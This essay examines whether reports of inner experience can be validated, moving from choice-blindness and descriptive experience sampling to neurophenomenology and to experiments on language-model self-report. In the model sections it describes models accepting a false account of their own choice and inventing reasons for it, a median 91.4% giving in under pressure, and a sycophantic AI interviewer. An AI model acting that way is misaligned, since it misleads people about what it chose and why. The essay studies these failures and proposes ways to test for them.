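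Some of the study's results favour the sceptic. Some participants said they had compared the faces feature by feature, while others said they had gone by the feeling each face gave them. Most of those who caught the swap had compared features, at least in part. Of the eight who caught it immediately, seven had kept a mental image of one face while looking at the other. Those who missed it had all gone by feeling, yet Petitmengin and colleagues judged three of their four descriptions to be particularly detailed and consistent. A person who chose by feeling could describe that choice truthfully and still fail the test, because the test depends on remembering a picture.

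A further control group could spend the same time recalling the two faces but answer no questions about how they chose. If this group caught as many swaps, the high detection rate would not be evidence for the descriptions of choosing. Those descriptions need a separate check, and Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing them with recordings of eye movements. If a person says she looked at the left-hand face first, the recording will show whether she did.

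*Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness* (Tewes, 2023) discusses two other objections. The cognitive scientist Tom Froese points out that the same person swapped the cards and conducted the interview, and may have unintentionally led participants to the answer. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewers gave no hints about the faces and that anyone can check this in the transcripts, but transcripts don't capture facial expressions. Froese and colleagues have proposed a version in which neither the interviewer nor the participant knows the full details of what was on display. Terje Sparby and colleagues doubt that swaps can measure the reliability of such reports, since nobody can access the original decision to compare the reports with it. Tewes answers that only clearer access to the decision explains the rise from 33% to 80%, but clearer access to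 the faces would explain it just as well.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also ran a version of the test on fifteen language models from eight companies. Each model read two replies, picked the better one and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly and falsely remarked that the model had preferred the other reply, and asked what made that one stronger. Across 200 pairs, nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed a reply as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement.

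Most of the models did far better than Wu's human participants, but their task was easier because they could look back at their first answer in the conversation. Wu therefore ran another version in which the models first gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models remained nearly perfect. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the statement against their own earlier wording, while others went back to the two replies.

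Neither strategy requires access to the state that produced the choice. Even in the second version, the letter was still in the conversation, so a model could spot the contradiction by comparing an "A" with a "B". Another model reading the same conversation could do this equally well. The failures are more informative than the successes, because when a model accepts the false statement and argues for it, its reasons follow what someone has just told it about its choice.

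A model that fails the test may still know which reply it chose. In a separate condition, the experimenter stated the choice correctly but favoured the other reply and urged the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A swap test that also puts pressure on the model would therefore confuse giving in with losing track of the choice.

In Wu's two experiments, the human participants saw a false record of their choice, whereas the models saw an accurate record and then a statement that contradicted it. A closer counterpart to the human experiment would change the model's own answer in the record.

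### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Lindsey did this with prefilling, a feature that lets a user write part of a model's reply. After showing Claude models a sentence and asking for the word that came to mind, Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

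A model could get this right from the text alone, by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. Or it could use its activations from before the word appeared, which may already have represented the answer it was about to give and which remain available when it processes later tokens.

To find out which, Lindsey kept the text the same but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. This technique is called concept injection. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread". Lindsey tested this on 50 combinations of sentence and word, and used the pattern for an unrelated word as a control. Adding the "bread" pattern after the filled-in word, while the model processed the question about it, had no similar effect.

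Lindsey proposes that the model compares the word in its answer with the word its earlier activations predicted. Normally the two don't match, so the model calls the word an accident, but the planted pattern makes them match. The visible text was identical in both conditions, so rereading it cannot explain why the model's answer changed. The answer must depend partly on an earlier internal state, which makes it grounded. It is still false, because the experimenter supplied the word.

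It's less clear that this state is an intention. The planted pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural answer when the model worked out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey accepts that there are possibilities between recomputing the answer from the text and consulting a stored intention. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the planted pattern had not overwritten the text. But a model could copy a sentence perfectly and still have a distorted representation of what the sentence is about.

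Even on the most favourable reading, only the answer to "did you mean it?" is grounded. After claiming it had meant the word, the model invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case, the explanation was so strange that the model took back its claim. Nothing in the experiment connects these explanations to the model's activations, so evidence that a model can recognise its own choice does not show that the reasons it gives are accurate.

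In a stronger test of reasons, an experimenter would alter both the model's recorded choice and its recorded reasons, leaving no contradiction in the text for the model to find, and then ask it to explain the choice. If the model defends the altered version, its explanation follows the record, and its explanations of unaltered choices deserve less trust. If it objects, it may have consulted its earlier state or just judged the options again. Using a similar model that had never made the choice as the outside observer could help distinguish these two possibilities.

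Swaps can show even less about a model's goals. Suppose a model says that it aims to be accurate, and an experimenter changes "accurate" to "fast" in the record. If the model corrects the record, it has identified its earlier statement, but that statement may never have been true.

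## Descriptive experience sampling and the case of Melanie

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that their experiments could not show what people would report if someone interrupted them mid-process. The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt had started interrupting people a few years earlier, using a beeper he invented in 1973 that sounded at random times. By about 1980 the beeper had become part of a method he calls descriptive experience sampling (DES). Participants carry the beeper through an ordinary day, write a short note after each beep, and later describe to an interviewer what was in their experience just before it sounded.

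### One beep

The writer Michael Pollan tried the method and wrote about it in a book. In a letter commenting on the book, Hurlburt (2026) discusses a beep that sounded as Pollan was thinking "we should go to Inspiration Point". Moments earlier, Pollan had pictured a muddy trail and then an asphalt one. He could describe both pictures, but he seemed confident that neither was still present at the beep. Hurlburt does not doubt that the pictures influenced the thought, but he leaves them out of the sample because he wants only what was present when the beep sounded.

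Participants usually collect about six beeps in a day and discuss them with interviewers within 24 hours. Most repeat this on 4 to 12 days, as Hurlburt (2026) explains in *Participation in and Discussion of Descriptive Experience Sampling*, a workshop paper that includes his chapter for the *Routledge Handbook of Introspection*. He asks them to describe the last undisturbed moment before the beep, as if they could go back a microsecond, though he doesn't mean a microsecond literally. The experience need not be brief, so a mental picture that lasts for hours counts if it was there when the beep sounded.

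Hurlburt studies what he calls pristine inner experience, which is whatever is directly present to someone in everyday life before an experiment or a decision to introspect disturbs it. This includes silent speech, mental pictures, emotions and bodily sensations, but not theories, generalisations or causes. If a woman says she was picturing a friend because he had hurt her feelings, the interviewer keeps her report of the picture and discards her explanation for it. Hurlburt took this restriction from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who objected to explaining behaviour by unobserved inner states. DES therefore does not try to find out people's reasons or standing goals, and can only test reports of what is in mind now.

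### What the safeguards are for

People who choose when to look inward will pick unrepresentative moments. Hurlburt and Heavey (2004) point out in *To Beep or Not To Beep* that someone who looks only when she feels observant will conclude that she always feels observant. And when she asks herself "What am I thinking?", that question becomes her thought. A random signal from outside prevents the first error and reduces the second. The signal has to be sudden and have only one meaning, because the experience is gone by the time someone has recognised a slowly rising tone or decided not to answer a ringing phone. Hurlburt has tried vibrations and flashing lights, but prefers a 700-hertz beep.

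Participants describe single moments because a question that doesn't specify the moment gets a vague answer. After the figure skater Michelle Kwan fell during a jump at the 2002 Olympics, a reporter asked what she had been thinking when she fell. Kwan replied, "Well, that's skating!" Hurlburt and Heavey note that the reporter had not specified whether the question was about the moment before the fall, the jump, the impact or the seconds afterwards. Kwan's answer seems to describe the seconds afterwards, so it would not help explain why she fell.

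The immediate note and the early interview guard against forgetting and against the stories people build to replace what they have forgotten. Hurlburt and Heavey also describe an experiment by Schooler and colleagues, who asked people to read a passage and press a key whenever they caught their minds wandering. When the researchers interrupted with a signal, the readers were often daydreaming and had not noticed. People cannot remember noticing what they never noticed, so unprompted reports would be incomplete even if memory were perfect.

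Interviewers try to ask questions that don't suggest an answer. They ask what, if anything, was there at the beep, because "What were you thinking?" assumes that there was a thought. Even when a participant volunteers the word "thinking", it can mean different things. Hurlburt gives the example of people who say they were thinking about having a hamburger. One means that he imagined its taste, another that she saw it in her mind, and a third that he silently said "I'll have a hamburger". People have few chances to discover these differences, because nobody can observe another person's experience and correct the word they use for it.

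The hardest errors to prevent come from presuppositions, which are beliefs about one's own mind that shape a report before the person has examined the experience. For example, many people believe they talk to themselves nearly all the time, and Hurlburt says most of them are wrong. In his samples, silent speech occurs about a quarter of the time on average, but individuals range from almost never to almost always. He thinks it is useless to argue with a presupposition, so the interviewer keeps returning to particular moments until the participant sees that they do not fit the belief. DES researchers call the attempt to set such beliefs aside "bracketing". They also avoid giving every participant the same detailed instructions, because someone who has just learned how to describe silent speech may assume she ought to have some.

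Interviewers have presuppositions too, so DES usually uses at least two interviewers and encourages them to disagree. This helps only if their presuppositions differ. In the roughly 100 hours of interviews that Hurlburt has published online, his co-interviewers are mostly graduate students, who may well share some of his presuppositions.

Participants get better at the task over several days, or at least change how they do it. An interview can help a participant notice more at the next day's beeps, but it cannot recover what she has already missed. The researchers therefore treat the first day as practice and leave it out of their analysis. They assume that later reports differ from earlier ones because they are more faithful. They cannot confirm this from the reports alone, because a participant who was learning what her interviewers wanted would also become more fluent and consistent.

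### Consistency and accuracy

Ordinary experience sampling also uses random beeps, but participants respond by filling in rating scales. Hurlburt worked this way in the 1970s, asking people to rate their thoughts on scales such as "self-critical" and "about the future". When he questioned them about their ratings, he found they did not really know what they had been rating and had no shared understanding of the terms. He had given up the questionnaires by the end of the decade. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015), in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, conclude that such ratings reflect an ill-defined mixture of presuppositions, judgments about experience and experience itself. They accept that the ratings can still be useful. For example, a scale might predict who will become depressed without describing anyone's experience correctly.

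*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as those from DES. If DES found silent speech in a quarter of someone's samples, a gap of that size would put the questionnaire figure between half the time and all the time.

Lapping-Carr (2019), in *Multimethod Investigation of Pristine Inner Experience*, compared DES with experience sampling and daily questionnaires. DES again gave the lowest average frequencies. All participants had also described their inner experience in general terms, and these descriptions differed from their later reports about twice as much with DES as with the other two methods. The beep alone cannot explain this, because the experience-sampling group was also beeped. The difference probably comes from the interviews and training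 in DES.

Lapping-Carr and Hurlburt's group both take the discrepancy as evidence against questionnaires. If the methods measure the same thing, the discrepancy shows that at least one of them is badly wrong. But the interviews might lower the figures either by correcting people's false beliefs or by teaching them to leave out anything faint or hard to describe. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need a measure of silent speech that does not depend on self-reports.

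In a reliability study, two researchers separately interviewed DES participants and sorted their samples into categories. The results matched well, and Hurlburt and Heavey report that they could reliably categorise the most common forms of experience. This shows that the categories do not depend on one interviewer's whims, but not that the descriptions are accurate, since a participant who wrongly believes that she heard a voice will tell both interviewers about it. It is also unclear how well interviewers outside a small group would agree. Hurlburt writes that he has not managed to train others to be what he would consider effective investigators, and that he does not know why.

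Brain scanning is a better test of accuracy, because a scan does not depend on the participant's words. In 2014, Simone Kühn, Hurlburt and two colleagues used DES with a participant in a scanner. At the beeps where she reported silent speech in the interview, the scans showed activity in areas involved in speech, including the left inferior frontal gyrus. This supports DES on the coarse question of whether she was speaking silently, much as the EEG recordings supported adults who said they had remembered the answer to a sum rather than calculated it. The scans cannot confirm the exact words she reported, or whether the voice sounded like her own. Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026) note in *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* that work combining DES with physiological or brain measures has been limited to small case studies.

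Hurlburt tried another kind of check on a participant he calls Fran, who said that no part of her mental pictures stood out from the background. He showed her a drawing that can look like either a vase or two faces. Most people see the two alternate, but Fran said she saw both at once. Her answer to this new question fit her unusual earlier description. But it was also a self-report, so a mistaken belief about how she sees things could explain both.

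Hurlburt concedes in a footnote to the 2026 chapter that no one has established the fidelity of DES or of any other method of studying inner experience.

### The chair and the rosy-yellow glow

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people can describe their experience accurately even under good conditions. He and Hurlburt presented opposing papers at a conference in Tucson, became friends and kept arguing. They eventually decided to interview someone together and publish the results. *Describing Inner Experience?* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2007) contains their interviews with a woman they call Melanie, interrupted by boxes in which they argue about whether to believe her. Melanie had recently graduated in psychology and philosophy, and she wore the beeper on six days.

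Melanie's first beep came as she was unwrapping a commemorative chair from her university. With it was a family tree for recording who would inherit it. She said that a voice in her head was remarking how funny it was that she had only just received the chair and already had to plan who would get it next. The voice was female and had her accent, but it was lower and smoother than her own, and she heard it as if it were a recording. It spoke much faster than she normally would aloud, yet it did not seem rushed. At the same time, she reported, she had a rosy-yellow glow in her head that had to do with the joke.

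Hurlburt himself did not trust all of this report. Melanie had first given the voice's words in the past tense, an odd way to think about something happening at that moment, so he thought she was probably not reporting exactly what had occurred. She also said she heard this inner voice whenever she was thinking, which her later samples contradicted. Hurlburt considers such general claims worthless from almost anyone, but he doesn't think they discredit the same person's reports of particular moments. Schwitzgebel wondered whether a false theory about her inner voice had also affected her report of this beep.

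Schwitzgebel was willing to accept that, at around the time of the beep, Melanie had a thought roughly like the one she described and felt some amusement. He doubted most of the detail, including the unfamiliar voice and the coloured light.

### Four objections

Schwitzgebel also has general reasons to doubt introspection that do not depend on Melanie. *Introspective Insecurity* quotes his 2008 claim that people make gross and lasting mistakes about even the most basic features of their current experience, including when they reflect carefully. Weisberg, in *Review of Russell T. Hurlburt's & Eric Schwitzgebel's Describing Inner Experience?*, repeats an exercise of Schwitzgebel's in which readers picture that morning's breakfast table and consider whether the image is equally detailed all over, and whether the less detailed parts are hazy or just unnoticed. Weisberg found that the more of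 these questions he considered, the less confident he became. Schwitzgebel thinks such questions are difficult because experience changes fast, people rarely practise describing it, and most of their words for it were made for objects in the world.

Hurlburt agrees with Schwitzgebel that people's reports about picturing their breakfast tables can be unreliable. He and Heavey make the same point with Schwitzgebel's example of John Locke and George Berkeley. Locke seems to have thought he could imagine a triangle that was neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other particular kind. Berkeley said he could not, though both were clever and trying hard. Hurlburt blames such problems on the lack of a proper method. While he and Schwitzgebel were writing their book, Schwitzgebel walked across campus producing silent speech in order to time it, and could no longer tell whether he was saying each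 phrase once or twice. Hurlburt replied that Schwitzgebel could largely have avoided the confusion by using a beeper, which catches speech that a person did not produce in order to observe it.

This is a good reply to that experiment, though it doesn't show that people with beepers get the details right. A reviewer of Schwitzgebel's later book, *Perplexities of Consciousness*, similarly suggests that the fault lies with theories on which introspection should yield general and causal beliefs without further inference. The reviewer acknowledges that Schwitzgebel also raises doubts about plain descriptions of present emotions, which this suggestion does not remove. In *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, Schwitzgebel (2013) calls himself introspection's "despairing and conflicted friend" and reserves "foe" for people who think they have something much better.

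His second objection concerns memory. At one beep, Melanie was brushing her teeth. She reported the bend in her back, the movement of her hand and the cold, gooey toothpaste. Schwitzgebel suggested that someone in her position might notice after the beep that the bathroom floor was cold, and fill a gap in her memory by concluding that she must have been feeling it all along. He compares this with eyewitness testimony, which can be confident and wrong about events that witnesses observed much more clearly than anyone observes a passing thought.

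Melanie answered that she had worked hard to keep to the moment of the beep. Hurlburt commented that she could be confident she had tried to avoid such reconstruction, but not that she had succeeded. He also replies more broadly that DES demands as little of memory as possible, because participants have only one moment to remember, make a note on the spot and have practiced on earlier days. That should reduce errors, but inferences of this kind would still be very hard to detect. The floor was just as cold before the beep as after it, so the inference would produce a plausible report whether or not Melanie had felt the cold.

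The same interview also shows why DES needs questions. Melanie first said that her mind was wandering. Schwitzgebel asked what she meant, since the phrase could describe someone planning her day. She explained that her mind had been more or less empty and she was absorbed in brushing. A written questionnaire would probably have recorded only that her mind was wandering.

Schwitzgebel's third objection is that questions that can remove an ambiguity can also create detail. Melanie first mentioned only a glow, and when Hurlburt asked about it, she called it rosy yellow. He asked whether she meant a real colour or a metaphor, and she said a bit of both. He then asked where the colour was, whether it was uniform, and whether it was more like a light or like the colour in a picture. By the end, she was describing an even, luminous colour that she could see in every direction at once, including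 behind her. Schwitzgebel suspected that she had come to take her own metaphor literally.

Hurlburt says that other participants have described literally seeing red when angry and could specify the shade. He thinks that dismissing a literal description as a metaphor is as much a mistake as taking a metaphor literally. He also points out that participants are free to answer "I don't know", do not seem to feel pressured, and are often surprised by what they report. Surprise is some evidence that a participant's own expectations did not produce the report. It is much weaker evidence that the interviewer did not influence it, because a participant might be just as surprised by a detail the interviewer had led her to. Readers can at least check the published transcripts to see who mentioned each detail first.

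Hurlburt was himself careful about what interview questions assumed. When Schwitzgebel asked whether the glow filled the part of space that Melanie's eyes couldn't see, Hurlburt objected that the question brought in facts about real eyesight, which need not apply to inner experience. He rephrased it to ask whether she was looking forward, up, down or backward at the glow, or all of these. His version assumed less about eyesight but still implied that she was looking at the glow from somewhere.

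The fourth objection is that there is nothing to check the reports against. Schwitzgebel proposed comparing cultures, since an informal poll of his acquaintances suggested that phrases like "seeing red" vary a good deal between languages. He asked whether Hurlburt would conclude that anger really has different colours in different cultures if only speakers of English and German reported red anger. Hurlburt said he would, if the people collecting the reports could set aside their presuppositions. So Hurlburt would treat the finding as a discovery about anger, even though it might lead Schwitzgebel to suspect that language had shaped the reports.

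In the 2026 chapter, Hurlburt answers that researchers can choose people who want to be accurate, teach them a careful method, and discard whatever could not be a description of experience. Any one participant might still be lying, but he expects the truth to emerge across many people. This seems too optimistic, because a large sample may cancel out individual lies and slips but will not cancel out an error that most people share. In Nisbett and Wilson's work, observers and participants made the same mistakes because they had learned the same theories.

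Pollan raises a different difficulty, that isolating a single moment distorts an experience that is continuous with what came before it. At another beep, Pollan was talking to his wife. The evening before, he had pictured blooming magnolias and rehearsed the phrase "wide berth" to prepare for describing these things. Hurlburt accepts that the magnolias influenced what Pollan said, but says that Pollan was not seeing them at the beep. He adds that many other memories could also have influenced it, and that people choose among them in ways that make a coherent story and leave a good impression. This is a strong reason to leave such background out of a description, but doing so discards most of what would explain why someone said or did something.

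### What they could not agree on

Asking Melanie could not resolve one disagreement about the chair. She had been looking at the family tree when the beep sounded, but said she was not aware of seeing it. Some philosophers believe that people with their eyes open always have some visual experience, even when their attention is elsewhere. Hurlburt says that most of his participants report only one or a few things at each beep, and that some persuasively deny seeing the page in front of them.

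Schwitzgebel told a few people in advance to check whether they were having visual experience each time a beeper sounded. They said yes in the vast majority of cases when their eyes were open. They may have noticed something that Melanie forgot because nobody had told her to look for it. Or the instruction may have made them pay attention to what they saw, which gave them more visual experience to report. Psychologists call this second possibility reactivity, a change in a state caused by asking about it. Schwitzgebel's results can't show which explanation is right.

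If people have many faint experiences at once and describe only the most prominent, Hurlburt's DES figures will underestimate how common each kind is, which could account for part of the gap between DES and the questionnaires. Hurlburt replied that Melanie had meant only that she was not paying attention to the paper, not that she had no visual experience at all. He added that DES is not meant to be complete. Schwitzgebel answered that Hurlburt retreats to this cautious position under pressure but makes stronger claims elsewhere.

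Cardeña (2009), in *Review of Describing inner experience, by Hulburt and Schwitagebel*, found that Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel each came to a more nuanced view of the other's position, but neither changed his mind. Weisberg suggests that they were partly looking for different things. Hurlburt believes that pressing people for fine detail helped ruin the introspective psychology of a century ago. Schwitzgebel wants to know those details, such as whether an emotion is more than bodily sensations. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe DES participants about roughly what they were thinking or feeling at a beep, and to withhold judgment about the finer points.

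### An AI interviewer

The method takes so much expert time that DES studies rarely include more than ten people. In 2026, Carmon and colleagues, including Hurlburt, described an AI interviewer intended to change that. They first had a language model read the transcripts of Hurlburt's interviews and copy his style. It did badly with volunteers. It drifted from the moment of the beep, missed unclear descriptions, accepted answers too easily and was sycophantic.

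The researchers then wrote the method as a series of judgments the model must make before each question. The model rates the latest answer on eleven points. Three concern timing, such as whether the person has separated what was there at the beep from what came to mind afterwards. The other eight concern the description, such as whether a vague word like "realising" has been turned into something specific. The model also sorts the reported details into three lists: present at the beep, absent and uncertain. New details go on the uncertain list unless the interview has clearly established them.

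It then picks one to three weak points and asks a single question, usually about timing first. The instructions forbid generic praise, agreeing with the participant's interpretations and pressing someone who has said "I don't know". They also include the rule that "fluency is not access", so a confident remark such as "I was thinking about my brother" gets a low rating until the person has given concrete details and roughly located the moment.

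The system can start an interview as soon as the beep sounds, which removes the delay of up to a day that worried Schwitzgebel. Researchers can now test whether this makes the reports more faithful. So far, they have compared the system's questions with those in Hurlburt's transcripts, had him review its interviews, and tried it on colleagues and on participants played by language models. Carmon and colleagues say they have yet to validate its interviews against those of human experts. Since Hurlburt was the only expert reviewer, the design may reproduce his habits.

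The simulated participants were useful for finding faults in the software. They also show that a good interview is not evidence of a good report, because a language model can answer every question about what was present at a beep even when there was no beep.

### Stopping a model at a random token

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put a language model through the full DES procedure. The nearest is *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), in which models repeatedly observed their own processing in a single run. Like DES participants, the models could answer that there was nothing to report, and some did. In one run of 1,000 observations, Meta's Llama 70B first reported a brief pause, which it named "Cerebral Hiccup". It soon reported "Meta-Attention Resonance", later described thought patterns repeating at different scales, and ended with the word "silence".

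Most of the safeguards are missing here. The model's stated task is to observe itself, no random signal interrupts it during another task, and no interviewer asks what a "Cerebral Hiccup" is. Its earlier observations remain in the text it is continuing. A model that has just invented a term for its inner life is likely to develop the idea, as a novelist would, and the experiment provides no easy way to distinguish this from observing something new.

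The random signal would be easy to add, since software could stop a model at a random token during ordinary work and save its state. Researchers have already interrupted models partway through their reasoning, as in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), but to test performance rather than self-reports. For DES, they would ask one copy the question and let another finish the task undisturbed, to see what the question changed. Choosing the moments at random would also keep researchers from testing only the prompts on which a model's reports look good.

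The short delay is less of an advantage with a model than it seems, because a copy can answer at once but can also see every word it has written, whereas Melanie had no transcript of her thoughts to consult. If a model halfway through a paragraph about elephants reports that elephants are on its mind, any reader of the paragraph could have said the same. To learn more, an experimenter would need to ask a second model that had seen the same text, or concentrate on moments when the activations represent something the model has not yet written, such as Claude's planned rhyme, "rabbit". A report of that word just before the second line of the poem would be more informative, although another model might also guess the rhyme.

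Neutral questions are easy to adapt to models. An interviewer can ask a model what, if anything, it was representing at that point, and accept "nothing" as an answer. Using several interviewers would work even better than it does with people, since each could question a fresh copy from the same saved state, and earlier interviews could not shape the copy's account. Agreement between the copies would still show only consistency, because they would share the same training and therefore the same presuppositions.

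Those presuppositions are the main obstacle. A model gets them from human writing and from what its developers taught it to say about itself, and an interviewer can't remove them over a week of conversation. Unless someone trains the model further, it keeps nothing from one interview to the next except the text that someone puts back in its context. It could learn from those transcripts to talk like a careful participant, with hedges, corrections and the occasional "I don't know", without observing anything better than before. Fine-tuning the model on interviews chosen because they satisfied the interviewer would make this worse.

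To check for this, researchers could train one copy of a model on interviews about its own randomly chosen moments, and another on the same interviews with the moments shuffled, so that the descriptions no longer matched the states. Both copies would learn the style of the interviews. The researchers would then compare each copy's reports on new moments with measurements of its activations. If the copy trained on shuffled interviews did equally well, the interviews had taught the model only how to sound accurate.

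## Neurophenomenology and the three-dimensional illusion study

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel had little evidence except Melanie's words when they argued over her reports. About a decade before their book, the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela proposed a second source of evidence for such arguments. *Neurophenomenology* (1996) sets out a programme in which trained people describe their experience, researchers study the matching brain processes, and each kind of evidence limits how researchers may interpret the other. Varela called this "mutual constraints", and later writers often call it reciprocal constraint.

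Varela was responding to the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Varela thought that no new theory would bridge the gap between brain and experience, and that researchers lacked a method for describing experience carefully. He took one from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that Edmund Husserl began in the early twentieth century. A person first suspends her habitual beliefs about what she is examining, which is the "bracketing" that DES researchers also try to practise. She then imagines variations on the experience and describes the features that stay the same, which Varela called "invariants", in words that other people can check. She trains until she can do all this steadily.

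Varela insisted that neurophenomenology was not a return to the introspective psychology of Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener, whose followers could not agree on whether people use mental pictures to solve problems. He blamed this disagreement on the experimenters, who had told their observers what to look for. As a result, the reports increasingly followed each laboratory's theory.

### Constraint and correlation

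In *Neurophenomenology*, which shares its main title with Varela's paper, Lutz and Thompson (2003) divide reciprocal constraint into three parts. The participant actively finds and describes stable features of her experience. The neuroscientist uses those descriptions to guide the analysis of the brain data. The results then lead to revised descriptions and may help the participant notice things she had missed.

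In an ordinary correlational study, a researcher might ask people to rate their alertness from 1 to 5 and find that the ratings rise with the strength of some brain rhythm. She chose the scale and the rhythm in advance, and the result gives her no reason to change either. But suppose a participant objects that "alert" covers two different states, being braced for the picture and being calmly open to it. The researcher splits the trials accordingly and finds two patterns of brain activity that had been averaged together, so the report has constrained her analysis of the brain data. If the "braced" trials then turn out to contain two patterns of their own, she can ask the participant whether those trials really felt alike. The participant may discover a difference. If not, the researcher has to decide whether the description or her reading of the brain data is at fault.

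The third part matters most for validating reports because it is the only part in which a report can turn out to be wrong.

### Waiting for a shape to appear

The best-known experiment in the programme concerned how the brain's response varies when someone sees the same picture many times. Researchers usually average this variation away as noise. In *Guiding the study of brain dynamics by using first-person data*, Lutz, Lachaux and colleagues (2002) tested whether some of it reflects the person's state of mind when the picture appears. Varela co-wrote the paper.

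Four people took part. On each trial, the participant stared for seven seconds at a pattern of dots with no depth. The pattern then changed slightly so that each eye received a different image, and a three-dimensional shape emerged as the participant fused the two images. The participant pressed a button as soon as the shape was complete, then briefly described the trial. The researchers recorded EEG throughout.

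Before the recordings, the participants trained intensively by repeating the task and describing each trial. The experimenters asked them open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. One participant described a growing expectation of nothing in particular, then a feeling of confirmation, without surprise, when the figure appeared. From these conversations, the participants developed labels they could apply consistently. The researchers grouped the trials by how prepared the participant had felt.

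| Category | Before the shape appeared | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Steady readiness | "Ready", "present" or "well-prepared" | Felt continuous with what came before |
| Fragmented readiness | Trying to be ready, but tired or slightly distracted | Slightly surprising |
| Unreadiness | Busy with a memory, a plan or a fantasy | Surprising, like an interruption |

Most trials fell into the first category. Two participants drifted into unreadiness, while the other two brought it on deliberately by fantasising, planning or picturing something. One of them also described a fourth state, an open attention without active preparation, which the researchers kept separate.

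The researchers then analysed the EEG separately for each category. Their measures included energy in the gamma band, which covers fast rhythms of about 30 to 70 cycles a second, and phase synchrony. Phase synchrony is high when the signals at two electrodes keep a constant timing relative to each other, like two clocks that always tick half a second apart. Many neuroscientists think it helps distant parts of the brain work together.

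In all four participants, gamma energy rose during the wait for the shape only on trials they described as prepared. Over the front of the head, gamma energy was higher and slower rhythms were weaker on those trials than on unprepared ones. Lutz and Thompson give more detail for one participant, who had 154 trials of steady readiness and 38 of spontaneous unreadiness, according to a figure caption. When he had felt ready, electrodes at the front of his head synchronized early and on average stayed synchronized throughout the trial, and he pressed the button after about 300 milliseconds. When he had felt unready, no stable pattern was present before the shape appeared. Its arrival disrupted synchrony between the front and back of the head, a frontal pattern formed slowly, and he took about 600 milliseconds to press the button.

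Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015) describe this result in *Neurophenomenology revisited* as a difference between prepared and unprepared subjects. In Lutz and Thompson's account, it is a difference between trials in the same person, so it can't be due to some people being quicker than others.

The electrodes, frequencies and timing involved varied widely among the four participants, but each person's pattern was stable across several sessions on different days. This stability matters because a researcher who can accept a different pattern in every brain will usually find one, even in noise, but a pattern found in noise would not recur across sessions.

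### What the reports added

The researchers could not sort the trials by picture, because they used the same kind of picture every time. They could use the button presses to separate fast trials from slow ones. The reports also described what each person had been doing before the shape appeared, which gave the researchers a reason to group certain stretches of apparently random EEG together. The groups differed in the seconds before the shape appeared, when there was no response yet to measure.

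It is less clear how much information the reports added beyond the reaction times. Participants described each trial after pressing the button, so a participant who noticed that he was slow may have inferred that he had been distracted. If distraction had made him slow, this inference would be right, and it would match the EEG from before the shape appeared. But an observer who knew only his reaction time could have made the same inference.

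An experimenter could rule this out by comparing trials with the same reaction time but different reports. If the earlier EEG still differs, the reports contain information that the response does not. Lutz and Thompson describe no such comparison. The experimenter could also use Hurlburt's beeper to interrupt some trials before the shape appears, when the participant has no performance to reason from.

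The two people who distracted themselves on purpose are harder to explain this way, because they didn't need to infer from a slow response that they had been distracted. But they knew because they had decided to distract themselves, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own plans.

Lutz and Thompson also limit the method to descriptions of experience. They point out that the errors Nisbett and Wilson found arose when people named the causes of their mental states, and they do not count such statements as proper phenomenological reports. So the experiment is evidence about whether someone can say that she was ready, but not about whether she can say why she chose a flat or what she wants from life.

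### Doubts about the evidence

Four people are too few to show how common these patterns are. The number of trials matters more for checking only whether one person's reports follow the state of his brain, and the comparison above used 192 trials from a single participant.

The training probably changed the states that the participants were reporting. Lutz and Thompson accept this and call it an advantage. They point out that learning wine-tasting or a second language also changes people's experience, and they think it would be extreme to conclude that such development can never give insight into the earlier experience. This answers the objection that training must spoil a report, but it doesn't show that untrained people are ever in a state of steady readiness. Lutz and Thompson leave whether they are as an open empirical question.

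The experimenters' influence is another concern. The participants supplied the words, but the researchers chose to sort the reports by degree of preparation and set aside other distinctions that individuals had drawn, such as how the shape unfolded. Olivares and colleagues quote a text that Varela co-wrote, in which the interviewer "provides hints and further training". Hints are one way that a laboratory's theory gets into its participants' reports, which was Varela's own complaint about Wundt and Titchener's generation. The participants settled on their categories during training, before the recordings, so they could not have shaped the categories to fit the EEG results. But they could still have learned from the experimenters what readiness was supposed to feel like. Interviewers who did not know the hypothesis would have reduced that risk.

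Even a strong correlation supports a report only as far as the brain measure can distinguish what the report describes from other possibilities. The participant in the main example said he felt a kind of fusion with the shape on ready trials and felt separate from it on distracted trials. The EEG supports the claim that his state differed between the two kinds of trial. But the recordings could have been the same if he had simply been attentive on ready trials and had picked up the talk of fusion during training. Researchers met the same limit when they combined DES with brain scans.

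Coseru makes a more philosophical objection in *From Phenomenology to First-person Phenomena and Back*. He argues that language, concepts and culture shape every report, and that treating reports as data for correlation assumes the structure of experience is already clear. He sees the programme's practical problems, such as unstable reports and the lack of clear criteria for validating them, as symptoms of this. Some of these problems seem more ordinary, because researchers could reduce them with larger samples, blinded interviewers and predictions made in advance, regardless of how experience is structured.

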